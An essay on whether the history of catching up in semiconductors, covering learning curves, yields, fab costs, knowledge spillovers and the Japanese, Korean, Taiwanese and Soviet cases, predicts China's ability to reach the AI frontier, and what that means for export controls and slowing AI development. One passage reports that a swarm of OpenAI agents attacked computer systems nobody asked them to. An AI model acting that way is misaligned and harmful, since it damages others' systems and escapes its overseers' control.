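# Does the history of catching up in semiconductors predict whether rival states can reach the AI frontier from behind?

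## What does it mean to catch up, and why compare AI with chips?

Technological catch-up happens when a firm or state that starts behind the leaders in a technology closes the gap. Semiconductors, the chips inside phones, cars, missiles and data centres, have a long history of such attempts. Since the 1960s, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have each come from well behind to the front of at least part of the industry. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Europe's chipmakers gave up on the most advanced manufacturing, and China is still trying to catch up.

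Some people argue that an advantage in chips reinforces itself, and infer that a state not already at the AI frontier will not reach it later. The frontier, in chips or AI models, is the best performance anyone has reached at a given date. The United States is currently at the AI frontier, and China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories chasing it, so the inference is in practice a prediction about China.

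### A strong claim and a weak one

This claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, only those already at the frontier can stay there, and whoever is behind when the technology becomes decisive remains behind. In the weak version, a follower can reach the frontier, but only slowly, at great expense and with the leader's help. That help includes licences, machines bought from the leader, engineers who trained abroad, published research and, in AI, distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one).

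The strong version has influenced Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration limited chip sales to China partly because of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would gain irreversible dominance. Donald Trump seems to hold a similar view. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him, via Reuters, as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

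Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, that more experiments turn up better methods, and that better models then help to build the next ones. On this account, a head start in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage", which keeps the leader in front. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose supplies it would like to restrict, which is a reason to check the argument but not, by itself, to reject it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence to religious dogma.

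But the paper does not go as far as the strong version. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, American policymakers leave loopholes in the controls, and Chinese firms catch up and even overtake American ones. In the other, the United States secures a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if it acts soon, so the lead does not maintain itself. Anthropic's position is closer to the weak version. It argues that Chinese laboratories stay close by getting access to American chips and models, and it recommends that the United States close off both.

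Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that AI is winner-take-all. It cites usage data from the programming tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. This is decent evidence against lasting dominance by any one company, but weaker evidence about states, because the lead could shift every month among firms in a single country.

### The chain behind an AI model

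A developer trains an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations over text, code and other data. The amount of calculation available, called compute, has been the main source of improvement so far, and it depends on a long chain of suppliers. The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The leading maker, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and prints finer patterns in fewer steps than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, install these machines in plants that cost more than $10 billion each (Conversable Economist, 2025). TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry. In 2022 only two other companies, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, could make processors in the generations below 10 nanometres at commercial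 scale, according to Wong and Plummer in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Most memory comes from Samsung, SK hynix (also South Korean) and the American firm Micron. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Nvidia, an American company with no chip factories, leads in designing AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. American technology companies put these accelerators into the largest data centres, where developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the leading models. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

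No state owns this whole chain. The United States leads in AI with the help of Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and a briefing from the Royal Australian Air Force notes that such chokepoints give Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan leverage. "Already at the frontier" therefore describes a group of allied suppliers better than it describes a country. This makes catching up harder for a rival that wants to do everything at home, but it also makes the leader dependent on its allies' cooperation.

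Chips bear on the AI question in two ways that are easy to confuse. They are an input to AI, so a country that cannot make or buy enough accelerators will struggle to train frontier models, regardless of how the Soviet chip industry fared. They are also a precedent, as a fast-moving, expensive technology in which a few firms lead and governments intervene. Anthropic's argument is almost entirely about chips as an input. The inference from history relies on chips as a precedent, and it could fail even if the shortage of chips holds China back for years.

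### Time lag and ratio gap

Two people can look at the same follower and disagree about whether it is gaining, simply because they measure differently. A time lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A ratio gap is how many times better or larger the leader's product is on the same date. If performance doubles every D years, and the follower is L years late, then

ratio gap = 2^(L/D)

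Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's calculating. Suppose the leader doubles the density of transistors on its chips every two years, and a follower reaches each density four years after the leader. The leader's density doubles twice in four years, so it is always four times the follower's. Now suppose that after year 12 the leader's density doubles only every four years, and the follower still reaches each density four years after the leader.

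| Year | Leader's density | Follower's density | Ratio gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 years |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 years |
| 12 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 4 years |
| 16 | 128 | 64 | 2 | 4 years |
| 20 | 256 | 128 | 2 | 4 years |

Between years 12 and 16 the ratio gap halves, though the follower has only reached the leader's earlier position. A headline about China closing the gap could describe this. Conversely, when the frontier speeds up, a follower with an unchanged lag falls further behind in ratio.

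The follower in the table is keeping pace with the leader. Catching up means shrinking the time lag towards zero, which requires the follower to improve faster than the leader, usually for a long time. If the leader doubles every two years and the follower doubles every eighteen months, a fourfold gap takes twelve years to close.

Which measure to use depends on the worry. Someone who fears that a rival will soon have today's best tool for breaking into computer networks should look at the time lag. Someone comparing how much work two countries' data centres can do this year needs the ratio. Either way, people need to specify what they are measuring. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that those who talk about "the lead" rarely do. A country can be ahead in benchmark scores and behind in robots, or in the use of AI in hospitals and factories. Here, "the lead" refers to the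 capability of the best models, along with the chips that make them possible.

Even with the quantity fixed, the units can mislead. Manufacturers name each generation of chip production, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser chips. These names stopped being measurements long ago. Wong and Plummer report that Intel's 10-nanometre node was roughly equal to the 7-nanometre node of TSMC or Samsung, so anyone who counts a company's lag in node names can be wrong by a whole generation. Measures of AI progress have a similar problem. Asia Society puts a batch of Chinese models, at their release, within a few per cent of the American leaders, while the research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at about seven months. Both can be true, because many tests stop at 100 per cent and scores bunch together as models approach the top.

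Researchers also convert between the two measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months on this estimate. At that rate, a very large ratio gap produces a modest lag, and a leader that gave up half its compute would lose only about three months of progress. The rate comes from past trends and may not hold.

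### What the inference has to assume

Getting from chip history to a forecast about AI takes three premises. They are separate, and the inference needs all of them.

Leads in chipmaking have to compound, meaning that being ahead makes the next advance easier for the leader than for anyone else, for example because costs and defects fall as a firm's total output grows. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, gives a reason to doubt that they do. Intel stumbled at its 10-nanometre node, and TSMC, which had invested early in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, overtook it. If leads compounded without limit, Intel should have been able to make a mistake like that and stay ahead.

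The followers who failed must also have failed because leads compound. A list of failures cannot establish this, since a state might fall short because capital was too expensive, managers backed the wrong technology, no demanding customers existed at home, or a foreign government cut off its supplies. An economy that cannot manufacture anything to a high standard will fail at chips whether or not leads compound, so its failure is not evidence about compounding.

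Finally, AI has to resemble chips in the respects that mattered for catching up. Taipei Times (2026) describes TSMC's system for combining process control, equipment, packaging and clients' demands as arguably the hardest of its kind in the world to replicate. Buying a phone with a TSMC chip inside does not teach a rival how to run that system. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that a thief could copy whole, and a rival can learn a good deal by querying it. If the difficulty of copying a factory held chip followers back, AI followers may have an easier time. AI might also have a source of compounding that chips lacked, if AI systems come to do much of the research that improves them. But the argument would then rest on that mechanism, and chip history would add little.

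### Why the answer matters now

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or access to them abroad. The case for them depends on whether followers need the leader's help to catch up. If they do, withholding it works, at least for a while. American policy in September 2026 was mixed. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Trump kept the controls on the most advanced chips and machines but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator that Beijing avoided to build up its own industry. Chinese companies could still rent the best American chips remotely, in data centres in Southeast Asia.

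The same question bears on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody asked them to attack. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers spent the time making the models safe. But in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian of GovAI, he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, had already argued that every month of lead would matter for safety.

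On this view, a lead gives the leader time to slow down, and the current lead of seven months looks too short for a slowdown of a year or two. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would be long enough, which makes the export controls and the slowdown parts of one plan. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal speed limits on AI-run research and repeats the call for "holding the line on export controls". He also favours seeking an agreement with China, which could provide extra time.

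ChinaTalk disputes the budget picture's assumption that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort, and estimates that without American models and methods to follow they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese ones would have six months' less new material to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. The estimate rests on thin evidence about how much distillation helps. If it is right, it complicates Amodei's plan, because blocking distillation would lengthen the lead but also make Chinese progress independent of American progress. Each month of American delay would then shorten the lead by a full month.

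A government's view of catch-up affects how much risk it should take. If followers depend on the leader, slowing down risks fairly little, and a leader that misjudged the slowdown and fell behind could hope to recover. If the strong claim is right, a country that falls behind once can never catch up, and almost no lead is big enough to risk. Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could be dangerous, because Beijing might fear losing its chance and move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

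## Why does a lead in chipmaking tend to grow?

Chipmakers get better by making chips. A factory that has processed a million wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips, has found and fixed faults that a new factory hasn't yet encountered. It throws away fewer chips, so each one it sells costs less to make. Lower costs help it win more orders, which give it more practice.

This loop is the main reason to think that leads in chipmaking compound. The size of modern chips, the price of factories and the habits of customers all strengthen it. But knowledge also leaks to rivals, and each new process node makes some earlier experience useless.

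### Learning by doing

Economists call the fall in unit cost that comes from having produced more "learning-by-doing". They usually write it as

unit cost = c0 × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output (everything the producer has made so far), c0 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.364, a doubling cuts the cost by 22.3 per cent.

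That value of b comes from Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a working paper revised in February 2026 that has not yet been peer reviewed. Foundries keep their costs secret, so the economists estimated them from prices. The Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade body, asks chip designers every quarter what they paid for wafers, and the paper uses 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019. The economists used buyers' reactions to prices to estimate the markup each foundry could charge, then subtracted that markup from the price to get the cost. They also allowed for foundries that sell cheaply at first to gain practice. The data exclude memory chips and identify only each foundry's country, so the model treats each country as a single firm.

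It is easy to misread the 22 per cent. It is the cut in marginal cost (the cost of one more wafer) for each doubling of "experience", and experience includes more than a foundry's own output at the node. Leaving out a constant that hardly matters at real volumes,

experience = own output at this node + 0.18 × own output at other nodes + 0.14 × other producers' output at this node

The last term is a spillover, meaning knowledge gained by one producer that helps another. Suppose a follower has made an eighth as many wafers as the leader, which puts it three doublings behind. If it learns only from its own work at the node, its costs are about 2.1 times the leader's (1.7 to 2.7, given the paper's margin of error on the learning rate). If it also learns from the leader's output at the estimated rate, its costs are only about 1.6 times the leader's. The table gives the same calculation for other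 followers, assuming two producers and one node.

| Follower's cumulative output as a share of the leader's | Follower's cost as a multiple of the leader's, without spillovers | The same, with spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1/4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1/8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 1/16 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Spillovers cap a newcomer's cost disadvantage, which would otherwise have no limit. Even a newcomer with almost no output of its own would pay no more than about 2.1 times the leader's cost.

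The learning curve makes a lead grow only if the leader also keeps a large enough share of the market. Suppose the leader has made 8 million wafers and the follower 1 million, and each then makes another 8 million. Their totals rise to 16 million and 9 million, and the follower's costs fall from 2.1 times the leader's to 1.2 times, even without any spillover. For the lead to grow, the leader has to make more than eight new wafers for every one the follower makes.

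Leading chipmakers appear to charge less to gain market share because of the practice it brings. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that if Taiwanese foundries, mostly TSMC, had ignored the value of future practice, their prices would have been about 9 per cent higher and their profit margins 8.6 percentage points higher. For Japan, the price difference is about 2 per cent.

A firm whose costs are double its rival's will probably go bankrupt. A government that wants the chips badly enough can cover the difference, but its money will buy half as many. The cost gap therefore limits the quantity of chips a rival state can make more than it limits the types.

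Hatch and Mowery (1998) found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, and not simply from producing more chips. A follower with good engineers can therefore get more out of each wafer than expected from its production volume, and a complacent leader can get less.

### Why immature factories make small chips

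Much of this learning shows up as higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Early in the production of a new memory chip, as much as 90 per cent of output can be faulty, but that share can later fall below 10 per cent (Irwin and Klenow, 1994, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*).

A speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin a whole chip, and a larger chip presents a larger target. The simplest formula, which IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* describes, is

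Y = e^(−A×D)

where Y is yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A×D is the average number of defects on a chip. If defects fall at random, e^(−A×D) is the chance that a chip has none.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 30% |

A large AI accelerator is a chip of roughly 8 cm². At that size, a factory with three times the defects of a better one gets only a fifth as many working chips from each wafer. At half that size, it gets a little under half as many as the better factory. Halving the chip size more than triples the share of its silicon that the worse factory can sell, but raises the better factory's share by only 50%. This is why a less mature factory makes smaller chips, as Huawei's suppliers do, and leaves the customer to link more of them together.

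The simple formula exaggerates the penalty for large chips, because real defects tend to bunch together, and a chip with five defects is no more useless than a chip with one. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, describes the formula that the American industry adopted for its 1997 roadmap, which adds a clustering factor, a:

Y = (1 + A×D/a)^(−a)

If a = 2, a value chosen for illustration, the yields of the 8 cm² chip become 51 per cent and 21 per cent. The better factory's advantage falls from five times as many working chips to about two and a half times as many, which is still large.

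Yield also depends on how many steps the process has, according to UMBC's lecture notes *Design Verification & Testing*. A chip has to survive every step, so a factory limited to DUV machines, which require extra steps, has more chances to spoil each wafer, however much practice it gets.

Yields mean little unless one knows what the factory was making, and a high yield can be a sign that the factory is behind. In the survey that Goldberg and colleagues used, buyers reported yields above 75 per cent on all their Chinese orders between 2005 and 2008, but on only 89 per cent of their Taiwanese orders. This is probably because Chinese foundries were making mostly older chips, whose problems the industry had already solved, while Taiwan was working at the frontier.

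### Factories that cost more each time

In the late 1960s an advanced chip factory cost a few million dollars. By the early 2000s it cost a few billion, and ICLE puts the cost today at $10 billion to $20 billion or more. People in the industry call this rise Rock's law. A single high-NA EUV scanner, ASML's newest type, costs over $400 million.

A chipmaker has to pay for its factory whether or not anyone wants the chips. Suppose a $20 billion factory has to earn back its cost in five years. If it runs at its full capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, the building and machines add about $11,000 to the cost of each wafer. If it runs half empty, they add about $22,000. A foundry with many customers can fill the gap when one cuts its orders, which a newcomer with one or two customers can't do.

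Revenue from one generation of chips also pays for the next. TSMC's capital spending has been roughly 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue since 2009, and was about $29 billion in 2024. A foundry with a tenth of TSMC's revenue, spending the same share, would have about $3 billion a year. It would have to save for more than three years to build even the cheapest factory in ICLE's range, and by then the leader would probably have moved on to another node.

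Cost is the barrier a state can remove most directly, but paying for a factory doesn't make it work. ICLE reports that around a dozen high-profile Chinese projects, backed by provincial governments and investors, collapsed after spending an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion without earning any revenue. It blames missing know-how and poor links to suppliers.

### Working with customers and machine makers

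Some of that know-how comes from outside the foundry. In 2010 Apple approached TSMC about making processors for the iPhone. TSMC took half the order, borrowed $7 billion, and had 6,000 people working around the clock to get a new factory running in eleven months. Apple kept Samsung for the other half, but according to an account that ICLE quotes, its chip team found it "nightmarish" to manage both suppliers. Apple then moved everything to TSMC.

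Apple's difficulty is common. A designer fits an advanced chip to one foundry's process, often working with the foundry's engineers for years before production starts. Moving the chip elsewhere means redesigning and retesting it. Most customers with demanding designs therefore pick a single foundry, usually the one they trust to deliver. That foundry gets the hardest orders first and learns from them before its rivals do. Customers may also pay it in advance. By late 2021 TSMC had received about $3.8 billion for future capacity.

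TSMC works similarly with the companies that build its machines, and the problems it solves with them can give it a head start at the next node. It is hard to say how much of its lead comes from this cooperation, because the evidence consists of company histories. Customers also leave, so their relationship with a leader protects it only as long as it keeps delivering each new node. Apple was Samsung's customer before it was TSMC's, and ICLE lists others that switched, including the American chip designer Xilinx, which left the Taiwanese foundry UMC for Samsung and TSMC.

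Joint work can also spread the leader's knowledge to its competitors. ASML sells machines to TSMC's competitors, and chip designers place orders in several countries. They can take what they learn in one factory to the next.

### Knowledge that leaks

Goldberg and colleagues estimated that each doubling of output cuts a foundry's costs by 4.5 per cent if the foundry learns only from its own output at a given node. The estimate rose to 12.4 per cent when they assumed that it also learns from its work at other nodes, and reached 22.3 per cent only when they let foundries learn from producers in other countries.

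Taiwan and Japan were the first to produce chips at the 90-nanometre node, and their prices started high and fell quickly. China started later, at a much lower price, which then declined slowly. The economists think that a Chinese foundry had picked up much of what it needed from Taiwan and Japan before it started. If it could learn only from its own production, the slow decline would mean that it had learned very little from practice.

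Another possibility is that China subsidised its foundries through their first, expensive years. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out. But in the 50 to 89 nanometre group of nodes, every follower country in their data had lower prices than Taiwan and Japan, so an explanation that applies only to China looks unlikely.

By their estimates, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made by a foreign foundry. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers as any one foundry, so foreign experience probably contributes more in total. It matters most to latecomers, who have made nothing at the node themselves but can learn from years of production elsewhere, while the leader has nobody ahead of it to learn from.

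The spillover estimate of 0.14 is uncertain. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.25, and at the bottom of that range a follower's figures would be close to those in the "without spillovers" column in the table above. The estimate may also include gains that don't come from learning-by-doing, such as those from better machines that every foundry can buy.

Irwin and Klenow had found something similar in memory chips thirty years earlier. They used data on quarterly shipments for 32 firms and average prices for seven generations of DRAM (the working memory in computers) from 1974 to 1992, and they too inferred costs from prices with a model of competition. Costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. A firm learned over three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one, and it learned as much from foreign competitors as from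 domestic ones. They found little support for the beliefs, held by many Americans at the time, that Japanese firms learned faster than everyone else or that they absorbed foreign knowledge without giving any back.

Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) also found that makers of EPROMs, another type of memory chip, learned mainly from their own output but significantly from their rivals'. They learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

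Three studies of different chips found that knowledge crosses borders, but the exact learning rates are less reliable. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, reports smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that make several products at once. The firms in Irwin and Klenow's sample came from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe. They traded with one another, licensed one another's technology and had governments on the same side of the Cold War, so their experience is a poor guide to how much a country learns when the leaders are trying to keep it out.

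### A partial reset at each node

Each new generation of chip technology brings new materials, new machines and new ways for a chip to fail, and experience with the previous generation helps only in part. Irwin and Klenow found that experience making one generation of DRAM made a meaningful difference to the cost of making the next in only two of seven cases. Companies therefore came and went between generations. When the industry moved from chips with 16K of memory to chips with 64K, seven firms entered and five left.

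Gruber found the opposite for EPROMs, where learning routinely carried over between generations. Goldberg and colleagues' figure lies between the two, with a wafer from another node counting for 0.18 of a wafer from the current one. Goldberg had put more weight on the carry-over in a 2024 Taipei Times column, where she wrote that learning was less specific to the node than to the firm. In the revised paper, practice at the node itself is the strongest channel, which is more favorable to followers.

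A partial reset reduces the follower's cost disadvantage. Suppose again that the leader has made 8 million wafers and the follower 1 million, and that there are no spillovers. If each makes another 2 million at the old node, the follower's costs are still about 55 per cent higher than the leader's. If each makes those 2 million at a new node instead, the follower's costs there are only about 18 per cent higher, because most of the leader's earlier experience doesn't carry over.

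A follower benefits from this reset only if it starts the new node at the same time as the leader. If it arrives four years late, it faces a competitor with four years of practice. Starting on time requires the new machines, the money for a factory and a customer willing to risk using an unproven supplier. ICLE describes each node as a fresh race in which laggards may leapfrog ahead, but that is little help to a company that can't start on time. ICLE also has a reason to stress how fragile leads are, because its paper argues against antitrust action in the industry.

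### What happens when the leaks stop

Goldberg and colleagues stress that knowledge spillovers are "neither automatic nor inevitable". They think knowledge spreads through licences, foreign investment, joint research, engineers who change jobs, and the customers and machine makers that foundries share. Firms can decline to license or collaborate, and governments can forbid them to sell. A follower that loses these channels can learn only from its own production, and nothing then limits its cost disadvantage. Leads in chipmaking therefore compound most where firms or governments can cut off spillovers. Goldberg and colleagues also reviewed the industry's history and found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

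In her column, Goldberg concluded that American efforts to slow China's progress were likely to succeed because export controls had effectively cut the country off from advanced foreign technology. Her research supports this only indirectly. The price data end in 2019, before the broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so they contain no example of a country losing most of its access. The model also can't separate the ways knowledge spreads, and a ban on selling machines will stop much more of it if most of it travels inside the machines than if it travels with engineers.

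A cut-off may also help the follower gain manufacturing experience, because buyers who can no longer get advanced chips from abroad turn to domestic factories. The learning curve implies that a follower making as many wafers a year as the leader closes most of the cost gap, even if it learns nothing from abroad. The follower benefits only if its factories can make the chips and its home market is large enough to keep them busy. China has a large enough market, and by avoiding Nvidia's H200 it keeps more of that market for its own factories.

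## Which countries caught up in chips, which failed, and what separated them?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan began by buying other countries' chip technology and ended up leading part of the industry. The Soviet Union, East Germany and Western Europe also spent large sums on making chips but never led. Six cases are too few to isolate one cause, since the countries differed in their economies, alliances and timing all at once. But they show that followers can close a gap, and they narrow down what a follower needs.

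Much of the competition was over memory chips, especially DRAM. Each generation of DRAM held four times as many bits as the last (1K, 4K, 16K and eventually 16M). A new one came out every three or four years, so a follower one generation behind was three or four years late.

### Japan

In the 1950s Japanese companies had few contacts abroad and no reputation with American suppliers, so the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) managed their purchases of technology. It decided which companies could license a foreign invention and guaranteed the payments. Goldberg and colleagues, drawing on earlier historians, report that MITI forced changes in Japan's favour in 40 per cent of the agreements it reviewed. Tariffs held back foreign competitors, and by 1976 Japanese producers dominated their home market for all but the most advanced chips.

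When Japanese companies had almost matched the American 1K DRAM, American companies brought out the 4K, and when they had almost matched the 4K, the Americans brought out the 16K. In *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (2015), Jang-Sup Shin, an economist at the National University of Singapore, argues that the Japanese companies escaped this pattern by changing their target and developing the 16K and the 64K at the same time, to be ready for the next generation when the Americans were.

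The VLSI Project, a joint programme of government and industry that ran from 1976 to 1980, also aimed to develop the next generation of chips. The government put in $300 million, according to CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*. Historians disagree about how much the project achieved. Joint laboratories received only 15 to 20 per cent of its budget, and most of its thousand or so patents covered small improvements. Shin still gives it some credit, because Japanese companies gained an advantage from small improvements to manufacturing. When Hewlett-Packard tested 16K DRAMs from six suppliers in 1980, the best American company's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese company's, and the Japanese chips were also cheaper.

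Japanese chipmakers could keep building factories through bad years because they belonged to large electronics groups, such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba, which used many of the chips themselves and earned money from other products. Antitrust rules kept the comparable American companies, AT&T and IBM, from selling chips on the open market. The American companies that did sell there were smaller and cut back whenever chip sales fell. Between 1973 and 1978 the Japanese producers invested 17.8 per cent of their sales and the Americans 12 per cent.

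Japanese and American companies developed the 64K DRAM at almost the same time, in 1979. Japan took the lead in memory sales around 1980, about 25 years after its first licences, and most American producers, including Intel, then gave up on DRAM. Intel stayed ahead in microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs.

### South Korea

Korea joined the industry in the mid-1960s as a source of cheap labour. Foreign companies shipped in parts and machines, had Korean workers assemble the chips, and shipped the chips out. Korean companies sold their first DRAM, a 64K chip, in 1984, about five years after the leaders had developed theirs.

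Korean chipmakers got their technology mostly from the United States. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) formed 22 alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985, and each bought companies in the United States to gain access to their engineers. Korean engineers who had studied in America in the 1970s came home in large numbers, according to the Korean Cultural Center (2026). Japanese companies shared much less, because they expected the Koreans to become competitors. In 1989 Korea still imported 97 per cent of its chipmaking equipment, and it exported about 90 per cent of its chips.

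Scholars disagree about who deserves the credit for South Korea's success. Goldberg and colleagues emphasise the state, which made semiconductors a strategic industry in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when income per head was about the same as Guatemala's. The state also founded a public research institute, ETRI, which pushed the big business groups into harder products, and it funded most semiconductor research through the 1980s. Shin emphasises the business groups, especially Samsung. He quotes a confidential report in which a government think tank advised, just as Samsung was preparing to invest, that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income per head above $10,000 and a home market that bought more than half the output. In East Asia, only Japan met these conditions.

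Both accounts can be right, because the state paid for much of the research while the business groups took most of the risk in manufacturing. Shin relies partly on interviews with Samsung officials, who had reason to play down the government's help, but the think tank's report does suggest that Samsung acted on its own judgement. The report is also an early example of the argument that a latecomer can't catch up without the leader's advantages, and it proved wrong within about ten years.

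Samsung's semiconductor division invested about 40 per cent of its revenue from 1987 to 1992, nearly double the industry average. In 1991 it became the first company to mass-produce the 16M DRAM. It led the world in DRAM from 1992 and in all memory from 1993, and Korea passed Japan in 1999. This success was in a small part of the industry. Kim (1996), a researcher at the University of Sussex, noted that Korean companies had reached the frontier only in a narrow range of products.

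### Taiwan

Taiwan's companies were too small to take such risks, so the government took them. In the mid-1970s, when Taiwan could only assemble chips, a public research centre built a pilot plant with technology from RCA, an American electronics company. Its engineers worked towards the frontier at public expense. The centre then passed what it had learned to private companies through licences and spin-offs, including UMC and, in 1987, TSMC. The state also offered cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land in a new science park at Hsinchu.

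Officials and engineers argued through the 1970s about what Taiwan should make. *Advancing Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry* (Huang, 2024) explains that the public institute recommended manufacturing for foreign companies because Taiwan lacked the capital and know-how to compete with its own designs. TSMC turned this idea into a new kind of business by making chips only for other companies. American designers could then sell chips without building a factory, and TSMC gained customers who knew it would not compete with them. K-Developedia, a Korean development site, attributes Korea's and Taiwan's different specialities partly to policy. Korean policy produced a few giant memory makers, while Taiwanese policy encouraged a wider range of companies and made Taiwan the leader in foundries.

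Taiwan took the longest of the three to catch up. TSMC passed Intel in manufacturing roughly four decades after the pilot plant. Nobody planning that plant could have known that most chip designers would eventually want to hire a foundry, so Taiwan's success was partly luck as well as policy.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet effort began with Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had worked on secret radar projects and belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring. They fled when the arrests began and lived in the Soviet Union as Joseph Berg and Philip Staros. In 1962 they persuaded Nikita Khrushchev to build a microelectronics centre, Zelenograd, near Moscow, which became central to the Soviet attempt to match American electronics (Asia Times, 2022).

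Soviet engineers mostly adapted American designs to Soviet factories. The CIA's secret assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the lag at four to six years in microprocessors and three to five in memory. Individual copies appeared four to seven years after the originals, and the Soviet Union was roughly keeping pace but not clearly catching up. These figures understate the lag because they count from the first delivery of each product. The agency thought that allowing for quality and volume would add at least several years.

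Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. If total past output differed by the same factor, the learning rate that Goldberg and colleagues estimated for modern foundries would put Soviet costs at roughly 5 to 12 times Western ones, assuming no spillovers. This calculation is only an illustration, but the CIA also thought Soviet factories produced too few chips to learn as American manufacturers did, who told the agency that large volumes quickly exposed the faults in their processes.

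CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries, blocked legal sales of modern chipmaking machines, but the Soviet Union got many of them anyway. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, an American government paper that Gates (1985) circulated as the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment acquired over about a decade. In the late 1970s, a Soviet defence commission set aside the equivalent of $1.4 billion a year to acquire Western hardware and documents for all the weapons industries.

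The paper claimed that this effort had narrowed the Western lead, particularly in microelectronics. The secret CIA assessment, written six months earlier, forecast that the lead in computing would grow slightly. The assessment deserves more weight here because it compared product delivery dates, whereas the paper was meant to persuade Western companies and governments to guard their technology.

Buying machines was not enough to catch up, as one Soviet purchase shows. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older kind made from wires coated with magnetic film. The factory was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than a twentieth of its rated output for that period. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company stopped making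 plated-wire memory the same year, so even at full output the factory would have been making a product its supplier had abandoned.

Soviet managers had little reason to fix such problems. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) found that American managers spent much of the day finding out what customers wanted, while Soviet managers spent it trying to obtain materials and workers, and the plan told them what to make. Thirty ministries were involved in personal computers. Chris Miller, a historian of the industry quoted in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, stresses the lack of a large civilian market, since the military was always Zelenograd's main customer. Relying on military customers does not by itself make an industry fail, because American forces bought 72 per cent of the integrated circuits their country produced in 1965. But they also made contractors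 share technology, and American companies went on to find civilian buyers, while Soviet factories never had many.

### East Germany

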